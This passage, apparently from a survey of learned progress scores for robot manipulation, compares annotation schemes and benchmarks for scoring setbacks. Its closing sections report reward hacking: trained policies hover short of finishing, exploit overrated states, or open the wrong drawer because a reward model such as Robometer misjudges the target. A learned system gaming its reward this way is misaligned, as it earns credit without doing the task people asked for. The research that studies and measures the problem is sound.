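*SARM* deals with uneven speed in T-shirt folding, where time labels for a fully flattened shirt range from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers had people divide each recording into named subtasks and mark the first and last frame of each. A program then computed the average share of time that each subtask takes across all the recordings. A frame in subtask $k$ gets the label

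$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k \tau_t$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share of subtask $k$, $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the subtasks before it, and $\tau_t$ runs from 0 to 1 within the subtask.

Suppose two people each take 10 seconds to grab a shirt and 30 seconds to fold it, but one flattens it in 20 seconds and the other in 80. The shirt is flat halfway through the first video and three quarters of the way through the second, so its time labels are 0.5 and 0.75. On average, grabbing takes up 0.125 of a video, flattening 0.5 and folding 0.375, which gives the flat shirt a label of 0.625 in both videos.

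Time still determines how much credit each subtask carries and sets the labels within it. If the slower person spends half a minute staring at the shirt, the label keeps rising. The method also needs every recording to follow the same plan, and the annotators discarded any that lacked one of the subtasks. Wang and colleagues' method is more flexible. A parcel that arrives with its shipping label facing up doesn't need flipping, so its recording starts with credit for the flip. This also corrects the error for a doll that already lies on its back and only needs pushing into place.

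The annotators threw out recordings with serious mistakes as well, such as an arm hitting the table hard. To show the network some setbacks, the researchers added reversed clips, as ReWiND does. They then tested the score on 36 attempts by a real robot, a third of them successes, a third partial successes and a third failures:

| Score | Attempts classified correctly, T-shirt | Attempts classified correctly, dish unloading |
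|---|---|---|
| SARM | 35 | 30 |
| SARM without reversed clips | 30 | 27 |
| ReWiND, trained on time labels | 27 | 28 |

Removing the reversed clips barely changed SARM's error on held-out human demonstrations, so their benefit appeared only on attempts that went wrong. On the shorter task of unloading dishes, stage labels without reversed clips did no better than ReWiND's time labels.

The researchers next used the score to choose which actions a policy should copy from 200 hours of shirt folding. Their rule compares the score before and after each short sequence of actions. Clear rises count fully, small rises count partly and falls count for nothing. After 40,000 training steps, the policies had twelve attempts at each task:

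| Training data | Successes from a flat shirt | Successes from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, copied equally | 1 | 0 |
| The 20 hours of fastest demonstrations, copied equally | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by the ReWiND score | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by the SARM score | 10 | 8 |

Keeping only the fastest demonstrations, a tenth of the data, helped with folding from a flat shirt, but in these tests only the policies weighted by a progress score succeeded with any regularity from a crumpled one. After 20,000 steps, the policy trained on the fastest demonstrations succeeded from a crumpled shirt once in twelve attempts. With only twelve attempts, the size of SARM's advantage over ReWiND is uncertain.

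### A mistake and its correction

Recordings with mistakes are useful if the network learns where the mistakes are. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask people to mark only the moment when a demonstrator starts to correct an error. Annotators find it hard to agree on when a grasp began to go wrong, but the start of the correction is usually easy to see. Their method, ReTVL, assumes this moment is a local low point in progress, so frames shortly before and after it should score higher.

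The training applies the Bradley–Terry model to such pairs:

$$-w \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_+ - V_-)/\theta}}$$

$V_+$ is the value of the frame that should score higher, and $V_-$ is the value of the frame near the correction. The weight $w$ shrinks as the better frame gets farther from the marked moment, and the temperature θ controls how much the two values must differ. With θ at 0.1 and values of 0.6 and 0.5, the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.73. Frames near a retry get no time label, while all others keep the label $t/T$.

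Qin and colleagues report that simply penalizing retries works poorly when training a network to predict progress. They don't attribute this to the labels or the network. One likely reason is that setting a lower target means choosing how far the value should fall and over which frames, whereas a comparison only requires choosing whether it should rise or fall.

They tested the method on four real tasks with 20 held-out recordings each. The columns give the measured rate at which each model put the frames in the right order:

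| Model | Before the mistake above the retry | After the recovery above the retry |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Robometer | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| RECAP value function | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| ReTVL | 0.74 | 0.97 |

TOPReward prompts a pretrained vision-language model, with no further training, to judge whether the task is complete, and uses the probability of "true" as the score. The RECAP value function is trained to predict the number of steps to success. Robometer, which was trained on a million recordings, was nearly always wrong on the first comparison, which requires the score to fall. All the models did well on the second, which any score that rises with time gets right. These measures give ReTVL an advantage because they follow the same assumption it trains on.

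ReTVL's effect on policies is more independent evidence. Qin and colleagues used each score to weight actions in a separate set of untidy demonstrations. Over the four tasks, with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 41 percent for plain copying, 63 percent with the RECAP value function and 80 percent with ReTVL. The gap between RECAP and ReTVL is about two and a half times its standard error. Opening a drawer was the hardest task, with success rates of 10, 40 and 60 percent, respectively.

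ReTVL would probably also help with the jammed peg. If a person marked when the robot starts to pull back, the value would have to rise during the pull. The method is weaker when an error goes unnoticed. If a gripper misses a spoon and keeps moving without it for several seconds, the frames just before the correction may all show the empty gripper, and the training would still rate them above the correction.

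### Setbacks that need no annotators

In *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a *world model*, a network that learns how scenes change over time, because they consider vision-language models weak at this. According to Nie and colleagues, the training videos are demonstrations edited so that some frames stay in order, others repeat and others run backward. In the drawer video, for example, the frame sequence 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 would get the labels 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

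The network learns from repeated frames that progress can stop, which it never learns from time labels alone. But repeated frames show no motion, whereas a person who hesitates keeps moving a little. A person who wanders for ten seconds produces ten seconds of new images whose time labels the edits do not correct. Like ReWiND's reversed clips, the edits also can't supply failure states that the original videos lack.

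For testing, Wang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 800 imperfect recordings in which people labeled individual frames, and they report that their model had the best results on it. According to Nie and colleagues, the benchmark turns marked hesitations and retries into reference curves using rules for how much progress a retry loses, so a scoring method does well by following those rules.

A simulator can supply the missing states. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, had a simulated robot arm carry out tasks in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. They then interfered with it to cause particular failures:

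- For a collision, they switched off collision avoidance, which sent the arm through the table or an object's path.
- For a missed grasp, they moved the target so that the gripper closed on air.
- For a fall, they added random rotations while the arm carried the object.
- For a jittery attempt, they added small random movements to the joints at every step.
- For a recovery, the arm first hit something and then planned a clear route.

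The simulator records when the gripper touches the object or the object leaves the table, so a program can label every frame. If the object falls, the label rises until the drop and then decays. This produced 12,000 recordings with more than 60 objects, and the researchers added simulated and real recordings from other collections to bring the total to 27,000.

The designers chose the rules that produce these labels, and some of the rules mix progress with quality. A jittery attempt gets lower labels than a smooth one, even though the object may be in the same place. The five phases suit picking up and placing objects, but not folding a shirt.

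On the test set, the model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the next-best model, a version of RoboReward. The test labels follow the same rules as the model's training labels, and the other models had never learned those rules. On real recordings from the DROID collection, the model's error was 0.259, while the other models' errors were all at least 0.48. An error of 0.259 is still large, because always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25 if the true labels were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

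Fang and colleagues also used the score to choose among 28 movements at each step. The gripper got closer to the target object on average than with the rival scores, although one version of RoboReward did better when the target was a can. This experiment tests reaching, which time labels already handle well, and provides little evidence about drops and collisions.

In reinforcement learning, the reward was the simulator's success signal plus the score, which was used as a state reward and scaled so that it could add at most 1 over a whole attempt. A robot that hovers at a score below 1 therefore earns less than 1 in total, which is less than the reward of 1 for success alone. The resulting policies did as well as or better than those trained on the success signal alone.

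### Comparing states without numbers

When a cup slips on its way to a shelf and lands back on the table, it is easy to tell that the task is less complete than before but hard to say how complete it is. Nie and colleagues base Event2Reward on such comparisons. They first train a vision-language model with time labels on about 20,000 hours of demonstrations and videos of people. They then add recordings in which something goes wrong, labeled with the event, its time span and a state to compare it with.

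For a setback that the robot recovers from, the penalty on a frame during the setback is

$$\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{after}}) + m\big)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the frame's progress score, $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the scores before the setback and after the recovery, and $m$ is a margin. If those two scores are 0.60 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.10, the fallen cup must score 0.50 or less to avoid a penalty. A score of 0.55 costs 0.0025. Other rules keep the score roughly level during a stall and stop it from rising in a failed attempt that gets no further.

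Nie and colleagues count a failed grasp as a setback only if the robot already held the object. ReTVL's rule treats a failed grasp that leads to a correction as a low point. If progress is measured by the steps left, it should fall slightly after a failed grasp, because the robot has to reopen its gripper and line up again, but much less than if the robot had dropped a cup.

The researchers started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol marked events in two passes, and a person annotated every recording that the researchers kept, without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on the main type of event in 87.56 percent of 8,146 recordings from RoboArena. Reviewers settled the disagreements.

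On real robots, Event2Reward outperformed Robometer, which learns partly from comparisons of whole attempts, by 22.2 percentage points on precise insertion and 8.3 points on handling objects. These leads were smaller than its gains over a bare completion reward, given in an earlier section.

The two methods differ in many ways, so Nie and colleagues also ran a controlled test on four simulated tasks. They started from the same model and continued its training with different kinds of supervision. Combining time labels with comparisons within a recording led to better policies than comparisons between whole recordings, time labels alone, or within-recording comparisons alone. This makes sense for a difference reward, because knowing that one attempt was worse than another doesn't show when it went wrong, and a failed attempt can contain a good deal of useful work.

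### Losing one subtask and keeping the rest

In long tasks, a mistake usually undoes only the latest piece of work. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use the example of a model airplane whose assembly has nine subtasks. The user supplies the list of subtasks in words. A vision-language model picks the one that is unfinished and estimates how far it has advanced, and whole-task progress is

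$$\hat P_t = \frac{k_t + \hat p_t}{K}$$

where $k_t$ is the number of subtasks before the chosen one, $\hat p_t$ is progress within it, and $K$ is the total. With six subtasks complete and a screw halfway in, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the screw falls out, progress within that subtask resets to zero and the total drops to 6/9, or 0.67. Each subtask counts equally, however long it takes.

To make the training labels, annotators mark the subtask boundaries and any stretches where the work went badly or where a physical failure undid it. Within an attempt, the progress label rises more slowly where the work went badly, such as during repeated misalignment, than in normal stretches. After a failure such as a dropped screw, the label returns to its value at the start of the subtask.

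REMORA and Grana use different conventions for lowering the progress label after an error. In REMORA's training labels, progress during an error falls no faster than it was rising before. Suppose progress is 0.73 and has been rising by 0.0005 per frame when the screw slips, and the annotated error lasts 60 frames. Under REMORA's rule the label ends at 0.70, and it would fall further if the error lasted longer, regardless of how much progress was actually lost. Grana's rule bases the drop on what happened to the screw and takes the label straight to 0.67.

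Cao and colleagues trained Grana on 200 mostly short tasks. On 50 tasks it had never seen, its error was 20.7 percent lower than the best rival's. They then adapted it to five long assembly tasks, using 15 annotated recordings of each. On the airplane and a toy car, it was more accurate than rivals adapted with 100 recordings. They measured error against curves built with their own rules, so these figures can't be compared with SARM's or DenseReward's. They also report that weighting actions by the score improved success over plain copying on both assemblies.

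Subtasks that can be done in any order remain a problem. The user can give a different valid order for each use, but has to know in advance which order the robot will follow. If the list starts with the front left leg of a table and the robot attaches the back right leg first, the robot gets no reward for it until it reaches that leg's place in the list. Describing the subtasks as "attach one leg" and "attach a second leg" might avoid this, as long as the model can count legs.

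Conditions that must last are harder to score. The formula assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. If the airplane's wing comes loose while the robot is fetching the screw, the score stays at 0.67 unless the model goes back and selects the wing as the unfinished subtask. The glass of water doesn't fit the formula, because keeping it full is not a stage that the robot completes. Event2Reward could learn from a spill if someone had recorded and marked one. DenseReward simulates a robot dropping what it is carrying, but not tilting it.

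### How much people still have to mark

The repairs differ in how much of the free ranking they keep.

| Method | What people supply | Where frame order still sets the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Observation history | Nothing new | Everywhere |
| World Value Models | Frame labels for 800 test recordings | Everywhere, through edited demonstrations |
| ReTVL | One moment per retry in 30 recordings for each task, and whether each attempt succeeded | Away from the retries |
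| SARM | Subtask boundaries in 700 T-shirt recordings, and a check for serious mistakes | Within each subtask |
| REMORA | Stage boundaries and error intervals in 3,156 recordings | Within each stage, apart from errors |
| Grana | Subtask boundaries, intervals of poor work and the outcome of each subtask | Within each uninterrupted attempt, adjusted for quality |
| Event2Reward | Events and reference states in every recording kept | Successful recordings without marked events |
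| DenseReward | Definitions of phases and failures, but no marks on the simulated recordings | Mostly replaced by the simulator's record of events |

Most of these methods rely on people to mark where the order of frames stops being a reliable guide to progress, then use time to fill in the values between the marks. Burke and colleagues avoided marks by letting the ranking model treat some frames as exceptions to the order, but that works only when the useless frames look alike.

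Marking boundaries is also easier than scoring progress. Cao and colleagues had 12 annotators label 100 recordings, with two reviewers checking each annotation. Numerical scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76 percent of the scores without changes. Marking subtasks and poor work took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90 percent. Fifteen recordings of a three-to-five-minute assembly would therefore take one to two hours to mark. Marking all 200 hours of T-shirt folding would take 300 hours, so it matters that SARM could learn from 700 marked recordings and score the rest itself.

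## Whether agreement with frame order shows real progress

Researchers often check a progress score by testing whether it rises over the course of new demonstrations. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) is the correlation between a model's scores for a video's frames and the order of those frames. It runs from −1 to 1 and needs no labels. But many of these models are also trained on frame order. A high VOC may therefore show only that a model has learned its training signal, and it does not show that frame order is a correct measure of progress.

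### A cup that falls off the shelf

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It succeeds, but its arm knocks the cup back onto the table as it withdraws. The table gives three possible scores for five frames:

| Frame | What it shows | Minus the steps left | Credit never withdrawn | Frame count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup upright on the table, gripper empty | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | Cup in the gripper | −2 | −2 | 2 |
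| 3 | Cup held over the shelf | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | Cup on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Cup lying on the table | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| **VOC** | | **0** | **0.97** | **1** |

The last frame is four steps from success because the robot must also stand the cup up. Compared with frame order, the accurate score ranks each of the first four frames one place higher and the last frame four places lower. The squared differences add up to 20, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 120/120, or 0. The frame count gets 1, as it would on any video.

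If the recording had stopped at frame 4, all three scores would have a VOC of 1. Researchers usually calculate VOC on successful demonstrations, which look like those four frames, so VOC can't distinguish a model that responds to the scene from one that just counts frames. A low VOC on a clean demonstration is more informative than a high one, because a good score should rise there.

VOC also comes in two versions. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, while Pearson's also depends on the spacing. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the frame order but a Pearson correlation of only 0.72. Frame order gives no reason to prefer even spacing, yet Pearson's version penalizes some scores that rank every frame correctly.

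### Labels that withdraw credit

Liang and colleagues built the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark for their survey to test scores on videos in which later frames don't always show more progress. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, so nobody staged the failures. For each task, the researchers listed the conditions in the instruction. Annotators then marked the moments when the robot met a condition, failed an attempt or undid earlier work, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. If an object has to stay where the robot placed it, this score falls when the placement is undone.

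There are far fewer separate attempts than videos, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and some videos reuse an attempt with a narrower instruction. In 73 attempts, the final label differs from a tally that never removes credit for completed actions. The researchers say this is more than a third of all attempts, so there are fewer than 220 attempts in total.

They tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They sampled each video once a second and kept the 17,381 transitions in which the label changed. The label fell in 1,702 of them, or 9.8 percent. An evaluator is correct on a transition if its score moves in the same direction as the label, and an unchanged score counts as a miss.

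Because falls are rare, overall accuracy says little about them. *Precision* is the share of predicted falls that were real, and *recall* is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. The *F1 score* combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was given the whole video and output a percentage for each second, had the best single-camera result on falls. Its precision was 0.736 and its recall 0.244, so its F1 was 0.366. For every 100 real falls, it predicted about 33, of which 24 were correct.

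### What a clock scores

Liang and colleagues included a control that outputs only the fraction of time elapsed, without using the video. The table compares it with seven evaluators. The last column gives Kendall's τ, which here measures how well the final scores rank different attempts at the same task.

| Evaluator | VOC (Pearson) | F1 on falls | τ for final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
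| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.646 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.182 | 0.081 |

The clock has a higher VOC than every evaluator, but it never detects a fall. RoboReward-4B has one of the highest VOCs among the specialized models but the lowest F1 on falls. Its F1 is lower than the 0.18 that a program would get by answering "falling" every time, with a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1.

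VOC still gives some guidance about falls. The 18 specialized models that can work from one camera form 153 pairs, and in 52 of those pairs the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 on falls. Choosing by VOC would therefore pick the model that is better on falls about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

Another control always answers "rising." The mean of its F1 scores on rises and falls is 0.474, higher than nine of those 18 models scored. Since nine in ten transitions rise, an evaluator can do well on most of the data without detecting any setbacks.

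Liang and colleagues also looked at the 131 attempts in which the labels fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the labels on most of these attempts. Robometer's output did so on 75 percent of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39 percent. But the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, because time and task state still rise together for much of a failed attempt.

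### What counts as a fall

The 1,702 falls have different causes, and some are harder to hold against a model than others.

| Cause | Falls |
|---|---|
| A failed attempt ended | 863 |
| The robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly | 704 |
| The robot lost a condition it had achieved | 66 |
| The robot put an object in the wrong place | 54 |
| The robot completed an action that had no effect | 15 |

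About half of the falls in the labels occur when an attempt fails and loses the partial credit it received while under way. A model that gave no credit for reaching toward a cup would have no credit to remove when the reach failed, but the test would still count a miss. The benchmark also fills in the values between the eight frames that Robometer scores, so a brief slip can disappear. An F1 of 0.214 therefore understates how often Robometer detects that something has gone wrong.

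The knocked-over cup belongs with the 66 lost conditions, where some models did much better. Robometer's score fell in 55 percent of these transitions, compared with about 15 percent of all transitions. VLAC-Cut, which has the best F1 on falls among specialized models using one camera, detected only 15 percent of the lost conditions, and RoboReward detected none. In one recording, a robot returning books to a shelf knocks the shelf over, and the label drops to 0. The researchers plotted the scores of nine models for this recording. Five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below, while VLAC-Cut's ended higher than before. But all 66 transitions come from seven attempts, so the percentages are rough.

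Misplaced objects were harder to detect than dropped ones. General-purpose models detected 4 to 35 percent of the falls in progress that followed a placement in the wrong spot when they compared two images at a time, and at most 6 percent when they saw the whole video. A drop looks like a setback, but putting a product in the wrong basket looks just like success unless the model checks the basket against the instruction.

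### Choosing among whole attempts

The final scores of the better models were much more reliable than their second-by-second changes. In 28 tasks, the attempts differed in how much of the task the robot completed. Picking the attempt with the highest final score found the most complete one in 85 percent of these tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75 percent with Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44 percent for a random choice. TOPReward did no better than a random choice, at 38 percent.

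Final scores can also filter recordings for training. Liang and colleagues ranked all the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth, about 20 attempts. Every attempt kept was a full success with Robometer, and 93 percent were with RoboReward, compared with 47 percent for a random selection. Part of this advantage may come from ranking different tasks together, since a model could fill the top tenth with attempts at easy tasks.

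VLAC-Cut detects falls comparatively well, but it gave half of 34 failed attempts a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. In all 34, the robot either made the right movements without the required effect or broke a condition of the instruction. Flora-Rewarder scored 3 percent of them that high.

These results support using the better models to choose among finished attempts or to discard bad recordings. They don't support rewarding a robot for each change in the score, because a model that misses a fall wouldn't penalize the robot for knocking the cup off the shelf. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of progress rewards, warn that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, so better policies wouldn't show that the score tracks real progress either.

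### Time labels are not the only cause

Training with time labels does not seem to fully explain these failures, because several of the evaluators did not learn from time labels alone. RoboReward learned to grade whole attempts, and VLAC-Cut learned from videos that people had annotated for failures and recoveries. TOPReward and the general-purpose models had no extra training for the task. The general-purpose models were also told that elapsed time alone is not evidence of progress.

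RoboReward's five grades are probably too coarse for this test, since its output did not change in 73 percent of transitions. All seven general-purpose models had higher recall on falls but lower precision when they compared two neighboring images instead of seeing the whole video. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's recall rose from 0.244 to 0.355, while its precision dropped from 0.736 to 0.326.

Some falls were also hard to see from a single camera. On 205 clips filmed by three synchronized cameras, giving GPT-6.1 Sol all three views raised its F1 on falls from 0.348 to 0.514 in pairwise comparisons. In 22 videos, the task was not visible at all, yet six of the seven general-purpose models answered "rising" for 55 to 99 percent of transitions when they compared pairs. The question allowed only "closer" or "further," so models could not answer that the task was out of view, and "rising" was usually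 the safer guess.

The benchmark can't show how much of the problem comes from time labels, because the models also differ in size, training videos and the number of frames they receive. Controlled comparisons, such as the tests of Robometer with and without failed recordings, are better for measuring this.

### Playing a recording forward and backward

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TimeRewarder, provide a separate check in *RoboValue*. They recorded people operating robots on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. The 2,792 test recordings include deliberate errors, some of which the operator corrects.

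They address the weakness of VOC with *Cycle-VOC*, which plays a successful recording forward and then backward as one sequence. For the five drawer frames, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. An accurate score rises and then falls. Cycle-VOC measures the score's agreement with the true direction in each half and averages the two. A frame count keeps rising, so it gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, for an average of 0.

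The table also shows two tests on recordings with errors. The *success test* checks whether a successful attempt at a task ends with a higher score than an unsuccessful attempt at the same task. The *recovery test* checks the score at every stage of an error and its aftermath. For example, if the operator fails to fix an error, the score must fall during the error, rise during the attempted fix and fall again when the fix fails. The evaluators received no demonstration of the task.

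| Evaluator | VOC (Spearman) | Cycle-VOC | Success test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 51.3% | 0% |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 90.4% | 32.5% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.94 | 0.83 | 90.0% | 26.5% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 59.8% | 16.0% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 28.1% | 3.1% |

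TOPReward-32B's result shows why the backward half is needed. If it did as well on the forward half as on ordinary VOC, its correlation on the backward half must have been about −0.43, so its score mostly kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work.

A high Cycle-VOC doesn't guarantee a good response to real errors. Robometer does very well on reversed recordings, probably because its training included rewound clips, but its score fell during the initial error in only about half of the recordings. The recovery test is strict because one wrong stage fails the whole recording, yet even random numbers pass it 16.8 percent of the time. The best evaluator, a version of Robo-Dopamine that compares pairs of images and also received a demonstration of the task, passed 38.8 percent of the time.

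The RoboValue results therefore match those from RRM-Bench-1K, in that the better models can separate good attempts from bad ones but are unreliable about what happens during an attempt. The results appear to conflict for RoboReward, which filtered attempts well in RRM-Bench-1K but did worse than random numbers on RoboValue's success test. Tied scores probably explain much of the difference, because RoboReward gives only five grades and the success test gives no credit for ties.

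The smaller version of TOPReward also has different VOCs in the two benchmarks, 0.38 in RRM-Bench-1K and 0.82 in RoboValue. The benchmarks use different recordings and types of correlation, and they run the model differently. VOCs from different papers therefore can't be reliably compared, even as measures of how well a score follows time.

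## How trained policies exploit a progress score

The benchmarks in the previous section test scores on recordings that the scores did not influence. During training, the score determines which behavior the robot repeats, so an error that is rare in recordings can become common. Suppose a robot arm has 100 equally common ways of moving near a drawer, and one of them opens it. A network gives that movement a score of 0.9. It gives 1.0 to a useless movement in which the gripper hides the handle from the camera, and low scores to the rest. On recordings of all 100 movements, the network is wrong about only one, but a policy trained until it always picks the highest-scoring movement will make the useless movement every time.

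In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward must be more accurate when it is under more optimization pressure. Picking the best of a few finished attempts applies little pressure, but reinforcement learning applies much more because each round of practice starts from whatever scored well in the previous round.

### Three ways to score high and fail

A policy can raise its score without doing the task in three ways:

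- The robot reaches a state unlike any in the training data, and the network scores it too high. The simulated robot that made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle is an example.
- The robot collects reward without finishing, like the one that held a drawer just short of fully open.
- The robot makes progress on the wrong thing. Told to open the middle drawer, it opens the one above.

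Estimating the network's uncertainty may reveal unfamiliar states. It doesn't help with hovering, which can earn more reward than finishing even when every score is correct. It also may not help when the robot opens the wrong drawer, because the images still show a robot opening a drawer normally.

A policy can also collect reward without finishing the task when the reward model reports success too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked a vision-language model whether a simulated robot had completed its task and used the answer as the only reward. In one nut-assembly example, the model reported success before the robot had finished. An agent trained on such answers collected increasing reward over five training runs but never completed the task.

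### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, measured how often training makes a robot act on the wrong object. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if it missed that target and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models could not access, determined the outcome.

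The robot used a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into a short sequence of arm movements by removing the noise in steps. Before training on any learned reward, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Each training run then gave it 5,040 practice attempts with one reward, and the researchers tested it before and after on the same 512 random seeds. As a control, some runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with margins of error of about 3 to 5 points.

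| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate rose with all four rewards, but training with Robometer made the policy better only at opening drawers, not at choosing the right one. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55 percent were successes before training, 52 percent after training with Robometer, and 66 percent after training with the simulator's measure.

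The researchers added three runs each for Robometer and the control. Over all eight runs of each, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a margin of 3.3. When training started from a different policy, which had already practiced with learned rewards, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. In 2,560 paired attempts from before and after this training, 302 failures of other kinds became successes, 189 became wrong-object failures, and 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced other failures.

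The policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm, without further training. Each percentage comes from 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in success between the two trained policies is well within the margin of error of about 10 points. The difference in wrong-object failures is 14.2 points, which is larger than its margin.

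### Which output the policies raised

Most of these runs did not use a progress score. In the main experiments, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight frames, given once at the end of the attempt. For RoboReward, the reward was its expected grade from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Only the three runs with Robometer's recipe used its progress output. The recipe adds the progress score to a penalty for each step and ends the attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of successes. If the step penalty is larger than the progress score, a policy can gain from opening the upper drawer both by raising its score and by ending the attempt sooner. The recipe runs therefore show that a reward containing a progress score can fail in this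 way, but not how much of the failure came from the progress score.

The results are still relevant to scores trained on time order alone. Robometer's success output also learns from frame position, since its target is 1 at the end of a successful video and 0 earlier. Robometer's training also includes information that pure frame ranking lacks, such as failed attempts and videos paired with the wrong instruction, yet Robometer still mixed up the drawers. A ranking network for a single task receives no instruction. If every demonstration opens the middle drawer, the drawer's position and the arm's pulling movement change together in every video, so the order of the frames does not train the network to rely on the drawer and ignore the arm. Such a score would probably reward the wrong drawer too, but Luo and colleagues did not train a policy with one.

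### An outcome grows when it outscores its competition

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that raises a reward $r$ while staying close to the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this restriction makes each possible attempt τ more or less frequent according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

β sets how strongly the policy has to stay near its starting point. When β is large and training is gentle, a kind of outcome becomes more frequent if and only if its average reward is above the average for all the attempts it competes with.

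On the drawer task, Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts an average score of 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the other failures averaged about 0.18. The table is a rough illustration. It applies the formula with β = 0.5, a value chosen to suit the illustration, and gives every attempt the average score for its outcome.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | After applying the formula | Measured after training |
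|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while attempts that achieve little become less common. Wrong-object failures increase even though successes score slightly higher. They would become less common under gentle training only if they scored below 0.32.

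Stronger training favors the highest-scoring behavior. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts from policies at different stages of training, all descended from the second starting policy. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had opened the wrong drawer. In a smaller experiment, a program learned which of 24 noise sequences to feed a fixed policy network. When one training method settled on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures became dominant and the success rate fell. A falling success rate would reveal this kind of exploitation.

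The usual test on recordings measures the chance that a random success outscores a random failure. It misses the problem because wrong-object failures are a minority of all failures. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored 0.85 overall but only 0.54 against wrong-object failures, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, against which Robometer scored 0.91. Robometer apparently detected that a drawer was opening but not which one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

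### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. They chose a second task in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy picked a cube mainly by its position, so the robot made a wrong stack instead of a correct one. The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks, excluding other failures.

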